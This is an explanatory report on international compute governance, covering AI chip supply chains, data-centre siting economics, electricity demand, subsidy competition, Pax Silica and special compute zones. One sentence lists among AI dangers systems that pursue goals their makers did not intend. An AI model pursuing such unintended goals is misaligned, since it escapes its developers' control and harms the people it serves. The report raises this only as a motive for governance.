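# International cooperation on AI data centres and their energy supply as a form of compute governance

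## What AI data centres need and why governments can set terms for them

Training and running a large artificial intelligence (AI) system takes a great deal of processing power, called compute. Compute comes from specialised chips housed in data centres, which are industrial buildings that need land, cooling and as much electricity as a town. Compute governance means influencing AI by setting rules on those chips and buildings. A government can block chip exports, attach conditions to a building permit or a grid connection, or require the owner of a large facility to report what is in it.

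Much of this happens inside one country, but it becomes international because no country controls everything a data centre needs. The chips in a facility on the Persian Gulf may come from an American designer and a Taiwanese factory, and the facility's users may live on a third continent. States therefore bargain over where data centres are built, how they get their power and who may use them. Some researchers want treaties that would limit or monitor compute across borders.

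### From chip to building

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones. To add up different kinds of chips, analysts usually convert them into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI.

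A server commonly holds eight such chips, and a stack of servers fills a rack. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), expects that by 2027 one advanced rack, the size of a large refrigerator, could have the peak power demand of 65 households. Fast cables join the racks into a cluster, a set of chips that works as a single system. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and distance slows this exchange, so builders usually put the whole cluster on one site. The site also needs transformers and cooling equipment. Builders increasingly add batteries, because the load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second.

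An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, the network and the cooling brings that to a kilowatt or a little more. So 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the average demand of 8,000 American homes. This rule of thumb overstates the power that new sites need, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which by the same rule would draw about 17,000 MW, or 17 gigawatts (GW).

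These chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. To train a model, a developer feeds in text, images or other data, and the chips adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions improve. Engineers count the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at a realistic 40% of its top speed, performs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and would need about a month to reach 10^26 FLOP, a scale that leading training runs now exceed. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, which leaves the weights unchanged. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but users ask for billions of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that inference already took up most AI compute in 2024.

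Training a leading model ties up thousands of chips on one job for weeks or months, which is hard to hide. Once the model is trained, a thief can copy its weights and run it on relatively few chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that no regulator could find every copy, so rules on how people use AI cannot prevent the worst harms alone, and governments also need some control over development.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

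Sastry and colleagues also made the now standard case for governing AI through compute. Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Data and algorithms are hard to control because they are information, which can be copied for almost nothing once somebody publishes or steals it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Skilled people can't be copied so easily, but nobody has a good measure of talent, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to steer it.

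Sastry and colleagues argue that chips differ from other inputs to AI in four ways. Chips are detectable, at least in bulk, because a large cluster needs a big building, heavy cooling and a power connection that somebody has to approve. They are excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two users cannot have the same processing time. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed and memory. Their supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms dominating the hardest steps. The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and rates no other input "high" on any. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast with data and algorithms is hard to dispute.

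For international policy, the supply chain is probably the most important of the four. Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. For the most advanced circuits, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of that memory, SK Hynix and Samsung (both South Korean) and Micron (American). TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package, which server makers build into servers. Epoch AI tracks wafers, packaging and memory as the three critical components of an AI chip. Memory is in especially short supply at the moment, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end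 of 2027.

Newcomers cannot quickly replace any of these firms. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. So a handful of governments, mainly those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, could put conditions on almost the entire world supply of advanced AI chips. They would have to act together, because a restriction by one is much less effective if a supplier in another country fills the gap.

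The same source gives several limits to this argument. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding the building does not reveal which models run in it. Some specialised models, such as those trained on biological data, could be dangerous with far less compute than a chatbot needs. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips, so any compute threshold (an amount of compute above which a rule applies) goes out of date.

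### What has changed since 2024

TSMC still makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, but Nvidia's position has weakened. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at over 90%. Stanford HAI now puts its share of total AI compute at just over 60%. Because these are different measures, the real fall is smaller than the gap between them, but rivals have clearly grown. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chip, the TPU, in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's running data collection, *AI chips*.

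China is trying to make its own AI chips, as critics of export restrictions commonly predicted, but it had begun before the restrictions and remains far behind in volume. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Whether the memory restrictions hold is as much a political question as a technical one.

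Excludability looks weaker than it did in 2024. Whoever holds a chip can deny it to others, but the government that licensed its export no longer holds it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among American policymakers in methods of checking a chip's physical location. Developers can also use chips without possessing them. Epoch AI points out that most leading AI developers rent their chips rather than own them, often through remote access to a data centre elsewhere.

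Measures of raw compute have become harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that between 2025 and 2026 the world's capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks largely unattended, grew 4.6-fold, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Inference depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed, so a rule based only on operations per second would miss much of the growth in agent capacity.

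Detection, however, has probably become easier because the sites are so large. The IEA uses satellites to track "AI factories", its term for data centres designed specifically for AI, and found that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months. Morales (2026), reporting on a later IEA study in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, gives a count of 93 large AI factories with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. That averages more than 500 MW each, or half a million H100-equivalents by the rule of thumb above. An inspectorate could plausibly monitor 93 sites, but not every server room in the world.

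### Where the compute is

The most repeated figure in policy papers is that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. It comes from Epoch AI's data on AI clusters as of May 2025. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a note from the bank MUFG that also draws on Epoch AI, puts the European Union below 5%. The data set behind these shares, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity.

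A newer method uses customs records. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so trade data show roughly where they go next. From these data, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news service, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of its chips are slower models. Two different methods therefore give an American share of around three-quarters. The Chinese share is less certain because of smuggling.

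The rest of the world has little AI compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less compute than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Australia and Italy had no major publicly known site in operation, and neither did South Korea, although two of the three memory makers are Korean.

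A data centre's location only partly determines who controls it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of it is outside the United States. The country where a data centre stands, called the host country, has authority over the land, the permits and the power lines, while the owner's home country has authority over the company. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares these two kinds of connection along the AI supply chain. It finds that firms headquartered in Switzerland have links to nine positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese firms have links to one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Neither kind of connection gives a government control by itself, the report adds, so governments have much to negotiate.

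### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and the IEA projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. An earlier, almost identical projection was slightly more than Japan's entire electricity consumption (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025). AI accounts for much of the growth. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, against 17% for data centres overall. The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030.

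Three per cent of world electricity demand is a small share, but it arrives quickly and in a few places, while power stations and transmission lines take years to build. This gives host governments leverage even if they have no control over chips, because a developer with the hardware and the money still needs permission to connect to the grid.

### What governments want from cooperation

Governments bring four main aims to cooperation on data centres, and few governments hold only one of them.

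Some want to limit dangerous AI development. Sastry and colleagues list dangers including mass surveillance, systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and help with biological weapons. A state that restrains its own developers gains little safety if developers elsewhere carry on, which is a reason to seek agreements that include rivals.

The aim of keeping chips from rivals, by contrast, favours agreements among allies. The United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue more broadly that the countries hosting the data centres will shape how AI develops, and that democracies should combine their strengths to stay ahead. Critics say this approach has drawbacks, including lost trade and retaliation. China has imposed its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking.

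Sharing access to compute matters most to the many countries, universities and smaller firms that have little of it. The United States, Britain and the European Union all fund public computing facilities for AI. A country that relies on data centres that are abroad or foreign-owned risks espionage, price rises and political interference. The IEA notes that data centres have already been targets in conflict zones.

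The remaining aim is to protect electricity grids and the climate. The strain on local grids is a larger problem than the effect on the global climate. The IEA expects emissions associated with data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would still be only about 2% of the electricity sector's total. A new data centre can raise electricity prices where supply is tight and lower them where power stations stand idle.

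These aims can conflict, for example over gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Developers therefore care a lot about time to power, which is the time it takes to get a planned data centre running, including the wait for permits and a grid connection. Many in the United States plan to generate power on site from natural gas instead of waiting for the grid. According to the IEA's analysis, a reliable on-site gas supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the load. Approving the turbines may help a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it makes a promise to cut emissions harder to keep.

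## What decides where data centres are built

A country can attach conditions to its land and electricity only if companies want to build there. Two economic models from 2026 suggest that cheap electricity matters less to where companies build than one might expect, given that the largest AI sites use as much power as a city. One model calculates what the same hypothetical data centre would be worth in each of ten countries, most of them rich. The other describes trade in computing among 85 countries, including many poor ones.

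### One data centre in ten countries

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy published the first model through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The earlier figure of more than $500 million for a one-year delay comes from this model. Their example is a 100 MW data centre on undeveloped land, which one of the large cloud companies pays for out of its own profits. The data centre runs Nvidia's GB200 chips, the most common choice for very large projects in 2026. The ten countries are Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The model's inputs for each country are the local costs of construction, electricity and staff, the efficiency lost to cooling in a hot climate, the tax rules, and the time it takes to get the site running.

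The result is a single number, the life cycle value. It consists of twelve years of cash flow plus a final value for the business, all discounted at 6% a year because money that arrives later is worth less:

value = Σ CFₜ / 1.06ᵗ + 8E / 1.06¹²

Here CFₜ is the cash left in year t after costs and taxes, and E is the average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Each chip rents for $10 an hour at first and works 70% of the time. At that rate the site takes in nearly $200 million a month, which implies about 39,000 chips. Rents fall as newer chips come out, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. On these assumptions an American site is worth about $10 billion.

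Phillips-Robins and colleagues then changed one condition at a time for the American site:

| Change | Loss of life cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
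| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Most of the cost of delay comes from the discount rate. A late site still earns its money, but at a 6% discount rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $9.43 billion today. That is a loss of around $570 million, close to the $543 million in the table. The figure is probably too low for a company that develops its own models, since it also loses a year of training and research while its rivals carry on. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this loss but don't estimate its size. Delay also costs more for anyone who pays more for capital. At a 10% discount rate, a one-year delay would remove about 9% of the value instead of 5.5%.

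### Time to power

The Carnegie model measures time to power from when a project has its main permits and a plan for its power supply to when its first chips run. This takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The ranking by value follows these times closely. The UAE comes first, 3.5% ahead of the United States. Finland and Canada are next, India is fifth and Germany is last.

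Changing how long projects take by a year or less can change how countries rank. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if its projects took a year longer, and would be first if they took nine months less. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster.

Connecting to the grid is the biggest problem for most operators. The reported wait to connect a new data centre is up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and northern Virginia, and under three in Italy and Malaysia. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. The UAE avoids much of this delay because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. An American project may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners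 and local governments.

Companies can shorten the wait by generating power on site. In the model, an American site with its own gas turbines or engines starts in 18 months, while one that waits for the grid needs 30. The 24-month figure is the average of the two. On-site power costs more per kilowatt-hour, though, and most operators plan to switch to the grid later. Large turbines also now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold its entire output through 2028. The American lead depends heavily on gas turbines, so it may shrink.

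War can cancel out the advantage of building quickly. The ranking leaves out the effects of the recent war between the United States and Iran, during which an Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues separately calculated how a prolonged conflict would affect the UAE, assuming a one-year delay, 20% higher costs for everything except computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 1% of capital spending. Under these assumptions, the UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States. An 18-month delay without the added costs would put it fourth, so those costs lower its ranking more than another six months of delay would.

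The insurance is expensive because the equipment it covers is expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt site at nearly $40 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts it at about $50 billion, according to the AI markets newsletter *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If capital cost scales with capacity, an annual premium of one per cent would be $40 million to $50 million for a 100 MW site.

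### How far to trust the Carnegie ranking

The model relies mainly on public data, but much of the important information is private. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and put more weight on the trends than on any one figure. This caution seems right, especially about the ranking of the leading countries.

The American timelines come largely from 20 projects in Epoch AI's database. Projects with on-site power took an average of 13 months to start, and those on the grid took 25. These averages include planned dates for unfinished sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues added five months to each figure because queues are getting longer and the database may over-represent unusually fast projects. The adjustment is reasonable, but it is more than twice the gap between the estimates for the United States and the UAE. The UAE figure depends mostly on one unfinished project,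 Stargate UAE, and the figure for India's grid depends mostly on two projects by the same company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate to low confidence in their estimates for countries outside the United States.

A larger problem is the assumption that a chip earns the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked this against the prices that Google and Amazon charge for an older generation of Nvidia chips. Prices in most countries fell within a 10% band, and South Korea's were 23% higher. But even a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the value of a site, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. South Korea could be a much better location than its 40 months suggest, if the same price differences apply to newer chips and to training.

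Revenue also affects how much delay matters. The Carnegie model's starting revenue works out at about $24 million a year per megawatt. By Cape Fear Advisors' count, contracts of three to six months pay about $40 million and recent three-year contracts pay over $20 million, but five-year contracts pay only $10 million to $19 million. Carnegie's figure falls over time, so the two sources are fairly close. If rents drop faster than expected, a year's delay would cost less and the price of power would matter more.

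The claim that electricity prices are secondary also needs qualifying. It is based on comparing a delay with a doubling of American prices, which are low. British industrial prices are about three times the American level. In the table, the loss grows in proportion to the price increase, so a tripling would cost about $880 million, as much as an 18-month delay. Expensive power can therefore count heavily against a country. The possible gain from cheap power is much smaller, because even free electricity would be worth only about $440 million to the American site, less than a year's head start.

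### Trade in computing among 85 countries

Many poorer countries have cheap energy and would like to sell computing instead of exporting gas or electricity. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models whether they could. In its Ricardian model, countries trade because their production costs differ, and each country can sell only as much as its capacity allows.

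The starting point is the cost of a GPU-hour, one hour of work by one graphics processor (GPU). Three inputs determine it: electricity, hardware and the data centre itself. In simplified form, the cost in country j is:

cⱼ = pⱼkⱼ + h + bⱼ

The price of a kilowatt-hour is pⱼ, and kⱼ is the number of kilowatt-hours a chip uses in an hour, including cooling, which takes more power in hot countries. The hourly share of the hardware cost is h, and bⱼ is the same for the building. The hardware term has no country subscript because chips cost roughly the same everywhere, at least before financing. Hardware makes up about 90% of the total, so differences in electricity and construction costs affect only the small remainder. Lokshin finds that production costs differ by just 12–20% across countries.

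The Carnegie figures support the same conclusion. In that model, computing equipment is about 70% of the cost of building a site. But chips last around four years and buildings around fifteen, so equipment makes up about 90% of the annual capital cost when each is spread over its lifetime. Another World Bank model, by Najles, Esteves and Andres, also includes skilled labour as an input, but it covers cloud services in general, which need more staff relative to their hardware than AI computing does.

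A foreign customer pays more than the production cost. Lokshin adds a cost for network delay and a premium for distrust. Again in simplified form, the price of compute from country j to a buyer in country i is:

dᵢⱼ = cⱼ × (1 + tᵢⱼ) × (1 + sᵢⱼ)

The term t stands for latency, the time data take to travel between the two countries. It is measured in milliseconds and is unrelated to the construction delays in the Carnegie model. Lokshin treats it as an "iceberg" cost, as if part of the cargo melted on the way, so that a more distant seller has to send more to deliver the same amount. According to Lokshin (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, the cost applies to inference, because somebody is waiting for an answer, but not to training. Training is therefore easier to move abroad. Latency may come to matter less for inference as well, since a user who gives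 an AI agent a task lasting several hours will hardly notice a delay of a tenth of a second.

The distrust premium, s, is the percentage a buyer mentally adds to a foreign price for fear that the host country might read the buyer's data, change the rules or cut off the service. It depends on both countries, so the same host may look safe to one buyer and risky to another. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $1.15 to produce in the buyer's own country and $1.00 abroad. If s is 20%, the foreign hour counts as $1.20, and the buyer stays at home. Because production costs are so close, even a moderate premium cancels the cheapest producer's advantage. In Lokshin's results, distrust among buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, eliminates nearly all the exports that developing countries could otherwise sell them.

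Actual investment fits this. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer in the model, but it has only 5 MW of data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the sector. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most data centre investment among developing economies, and all three are in the middle of the cost ranking. This doesn't prove that distrust is the reason, since Kyrgyzstan is also small and remote. One exception is Armenia, which is not an obvious hub but is installing 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion investment.

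### Cheap power against cheap finance

A worked example shows how little cheap electricity can do. Take a chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. That is somewhat more than an H100 needs and less than a GB200. If one country's electricity is five cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than another's, the saving is:

1.4 kW × $0.05 = $0.07 per GPU-hour

Lokshin considers a case where a locally financed operator in a developing country pays ten percentage points more for capital than large cloud companies from rich countries do. This adds about $0.29 to the cost of each GPU-hour, four times what the cheaper electricity saves. The amount is plausible, because ten per cent a year on $25,000 of equipment is $2,500, or about $0.29 for each of the year's 8,760 hours.

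To offset this disadvantage with cheaper electricity alone, the developing country would need power about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than its competitor's. In the Carnegie model, the full cost of power for an American data centre is 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even free electricity would save the operator only about ten cents an hour compared with the American site.

The disadvantage disappears if a company with cheap capital builds the site instead. Microsoft, for example, can build in Kenya without paying Kenyan interest rates. This is one reason governments of poorer countries seek out big American companies, even though foreign ownership leaves them with less control over the facility. Local ownership is possible, but somebody has to cover the extra financing costs.

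### Comparing the two models

The two papers can't establish whether speed matters more than trust, because each model omits the other's most important variable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a rich American company with the same cost of capital in every country, and customers who pay the same price wherever the chips are, so finance and trust can't explain much in their results, except in the war scenarios. Lokshin's data include no construction times.

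An extra $0.29 an hour on all 39,000 chips of the Carnegie site would cost about $100 million a year. After roughly seven years, at a 6% discount rate, the total would match the cost of a one-year delay. The two models assume different chips, so the comparison is accurate only to an order of magnitude, but it suggests that a large financing gap is at least as serious as a slow grid connection.

Lokshin's model relies on uncertain inputs. The electricity prices for around 20 countries were compiled by hand from several sources, and the figures for installed capacity are estimates. The measure of grid reliability combines the World Bank's governance scores with Lokshin's own judgement of each grid and an adjustment for sanctions, so good institutions may appear important partly because of how the measure is built. The premium for distrust is the weakest input, because none of the listed data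 sets records what buyers pay to avoid a host they distrust. The finding about lost exports depends on this premium.

The two models' agreement on electricity is more convincing because they use different data and cover different kinds of country. Chips dominate the cost of computing and sell for similar prices around the world. That part of the argument would hold even if there were fairly large errors in the other inputs.

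### What governments can change

If this is right, subsidised electricity is a poor way to attract data centres. Tax breaks do matter, since losing state incentives would hurt an American site about as much as a six-month delay. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators, which could lift it above the United States in the Carnegie ranking under optimistic assumptions. But the public pays for these measures, and the benefits often go to companies that would have built anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend shortening the wait instead.

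Some of that wait depends on policy. Texas granted a permit for ten gas turbines at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene 11 days after the application. Texas also lets new power stations connect before all grid upgrades are complete if they reduce output when lines are full. They connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the United States. Charging developers for a place in the queue also helps. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data centre power requests disappear when applicants have to pay. However, a shorter review may miss environmental damage, and a hasty connection may strain old equipment.

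The evidence is stronger for grid connections than for permits. The Carnegie timeline starts only once a project has its main permits, so it excludes much of the planning time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an industry operator who said that companies seek permits for several sites in parallel and that getting power is the tighter constraint.

Governments can also bargain with speed. If a year is worth $543 million to the owner of a 100 MW site, a government that can save the owner a year can ask for a lot in return, such as payment for new power lines, clean electricity or reports on who uses the chips. A government that asks for too much, or takes too long to decide, may lose the project. The model implies that Finland, Canada and India are all within about 5.5% of the United States in value, so American conditions that added a year would make each of them more attractive than the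 United States.

Finance and trust are harder for a host country to change alone. Lokshin lists what buyers and investors look for: data rules that courts enforce, stable regulation, power contracts that the state will honour, access to finance and good relations with the buyer's country. A government can pass a data protection law by itself, but foreign customers may doubt that it will obey the law in a crisis. An agreement with the buyers' governments could reduce that doubt, and a loan guarantee from a richer state or a development bank could narrow the financing gap.

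## Coordinating the choice of sites among countries

Governments mostly compete for data centres, each offering its own permits and tax breaks for companies to compare. They could instead coordinate by speeding up approval of one another's projects, setting up zones with common rules, limiting subsidies, and spreading capacity so that no single region becomes critical. So far they have signed general declarations and created zones at home, but have agreed on very little about where data centres should go.

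### What governments could agree on

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that allies fast-track one another's AI projects through the security reviews that many countries apply to foreign investment. For example, if an American cloud company and a Canadian pension fund want to build in Australia, the Australian government may examine the deal first. The United States, the European Union (EU), Canada and Japan have similar procedures. A fast track would probably save only a modest amount of time, because most of the delay comes from grid connections, which are separate from these reviews.

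Agreed zones would be places where several governments have approved data centres in principle and apply the same rules on permits, electricity and security. Companies could compare sites more easily, and no government could win a project by lowering its standards.

A limit on subsidies could cover tax breaks, grants and discounts on electricity. The EU already limits subsidies to companies in general. Under its state aid law, a member state usually needs the European Commission's approval before it subsidises a company in a way that could distort trade within the Union. No comparable system covers competition between, say, Germany and India.

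To spread capacity, governments would have to persuade companies to build in places they would not choose for speed alone. They could do this with public funding or with export rules that favour certain countries. Spreading capacity would give some protection against war, blackouts and political pressure, a benefit that companies may not fully count when they pick sites.

### A subsidy game with two countries

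Suppose a company will build one 100 MW data centre in either country A or country B, which suit it equally well. Each government values hosting the site at an invented figure of $800 million in taxes, jobs and influence. Each can offer a subsidy of $300 million, slightly less than what state tax incentives are worth to an American site of this size in the Carnegie model. If the offers are equal, the company chooses at random, with even odds. The table gives each country's expected gain in millions of dollars, with A's first.

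| | B offers nothing | B offers $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| A offers nothing | 400, 400 | 0, 500 |
| A offers $300 million | 500, 0 | 250, 250 |

If B offers nothing, A can expect 400 by doing the same, or be sure of 500 by paying the subsidy. If B pays, A gets nothing unless it pays too. Whatever B does, A does better by paying, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both pay and each expects 250, instead of the 400 it could expect if neither paid.

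Once both countries offer $300 million, A could offer $350 million and be certain to gain $450 million. B then has a reason to offer $400 million, and the bidding can continue until the subsidy approaches $800 million and the winner gains almost nothing from hosting. The company would have built in one of the two countries anyway, so their taxpayers together get nothing for the money. Real offers are large enough for this to matter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that India's tax holiday could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars.

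An agreement to offer nothing would raise each country's expected gain from 250 to 400. Each would still be tempted to cheat, since a secret subsidy brings in 500 this time. But if the other country then subsidises every later project, the cheat expects only 250 from each of those. Let p be the chance, after each project, that another one follows. Keeping the agreement pays if:

400 / (1 − p) ≥ 500 + 250p / (1 − p)

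This simplifies to p ≥ 0.4. The agreement can therefore hold while governments expect a steady flow of projects, but it becomes fragile if they think the boom is about to end. Governments also have to be able to detect cheating, which is difficult because a subsidy can take the form of cheap land or a free power line.

An agreement to limit subsidies needs to include most of the serious competitors. If A and B offer nothing and a country outside the agreement offers $300 million, the outsider wins the site and A and B both get zero. Differences in speed also make an agreement harder. If A can get the site running a year sooner than B, the company will choose A whenever neither subsidises. B would therefore gain nothing from a ban on subsidies and would want something in return for signing, such as a guaranteed share of sites or help with its grid. Limits on subsidies should be easiest to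 agree among countries that build about equally fast.

Competition on speed is usually less wasteful than competition on subsidies. A government that shortens a queue by managing it better creates value, while a subsidy only moves money to the company. But if the government saves time by skipping environmental checks, the people living nearby bear any resulting harm.

### Pax Silica and China's alternative

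The largest attempt at coordination is Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology policy think tank, counts 25 signatories of the founding declaration by August 2026. The founders were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. These countries have since joined them:

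- in Europe: Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal and Sweden
- in Asia and the Gulf: India, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar and the UAE
- in Latin America: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay

The EU signed separately in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Netherlands, home of ASML, takes part but has not signed. Canada and Taiwan, home of TSMC, are observers.

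The *Pax Silica Declaration* is in effect but not binding. Its one sentence on data centres lists them with fibre-optic cables among the "trusted information networks" that the signatories want to build. The signatories promise shared efforts on incentives without limiting those incentives, and the declaration contains nothing about choosing sites.

In November 2026 ten of the signatories adopted the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups. One would deal with secure industrial hubs, which is the closest Pax Silica has come to coordinating the choice of sites. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but public records did not show how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent.

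Pax Silica's projects so far mostly concern other parts of the supply chain. They include a system for checking cargo in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University, and a planned industrial zone in the Philippines for work such as chip packaging and mineral processing. The cargo system could eventually help catch smuggled chips. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but found few tangible results after its June summit, and urged the United States to show concrete investments by December.

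China proposed its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. It now has members, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues still called it a proposal in June 2026. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to it and have also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so at least some countries see no need to choose between the two. The organisation covers cooperation on AI in general, of which data centres are only a small part.

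### Special zones in Britain and the EU

Britain has gone further than either group in choosing specific sites, but only on its own territory. Its government has set up AI Growth Zones, which offer data centres discounted electricity, faster planning approval and quicker grid connections. The main benefit, connecting to the grid up to five years sooner, is still a target. France has identified twelve sites where it has already dealt with land permits, and four more next to power stations. These are separate national schemes, and Britain's electricity discount is itself part of the competition to attract data centres with subsidies.

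*AI data centres in Europe*, a submission to the European Commission by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls for an EU law requiring most member states to create at least one Special Compute Zone. Each zone would start with 200 MW of electrical capacity and grow to between 500 and 1,000 MW by 2030. Developers would apply through a single office and could start building if authorities did not decide within 180 days.

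A government would normally review each data centre individually. In a special compute zone, it would assess the area's environment in advance and publish conditions on matters such as noise, water and energy. Any project that met the conditions could go ahead unless somebody formally challenged it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones*, a companion explainer, recommends closed coal plants as sites because many still have grid connections of 500 MW or more. Smaller countries would have lighter obligations. A hub at EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, would help governments find sites and settle cross-border problems.

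If all 27 member states each opened a 200 MW zone, the total would be 5.4 GW, about a fifth of the 25 GW by which the consultancy McKinsey expects European demand for data centres to grow between 2024 and 2030. Zones of 1,000 MW each could cover all of that growth. The evidence that the fast permits would work comes mainly from Spain, where a similar rule for solar farms reportedly halved permitting times. This is encouraging, but the comparison is not very close because solar farms supply electricity to the grid, while data centres consume it.

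The Centre for Future Generations wants an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state, because a directive would need 27 national laws, which could differ. A regulation would make the proposal the only scheme described here with binding rules on sites in several countries. It would also require governments to give up some control over their own land, so the think tank expects it to be harder to pass.

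### Local opposition and moratoria

While governments look for sites, many residents are trying to keep data centres out. Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reports that voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans in the American midterm elections of November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to *NBC exit poll* from the trade news service DCD. Loudoun County, part of northern Virginia's huge data centre cluster, had already voted in September to pause new applications, DCD reported. A Virginia senator has proposed a three-year moratorium for the whole state.

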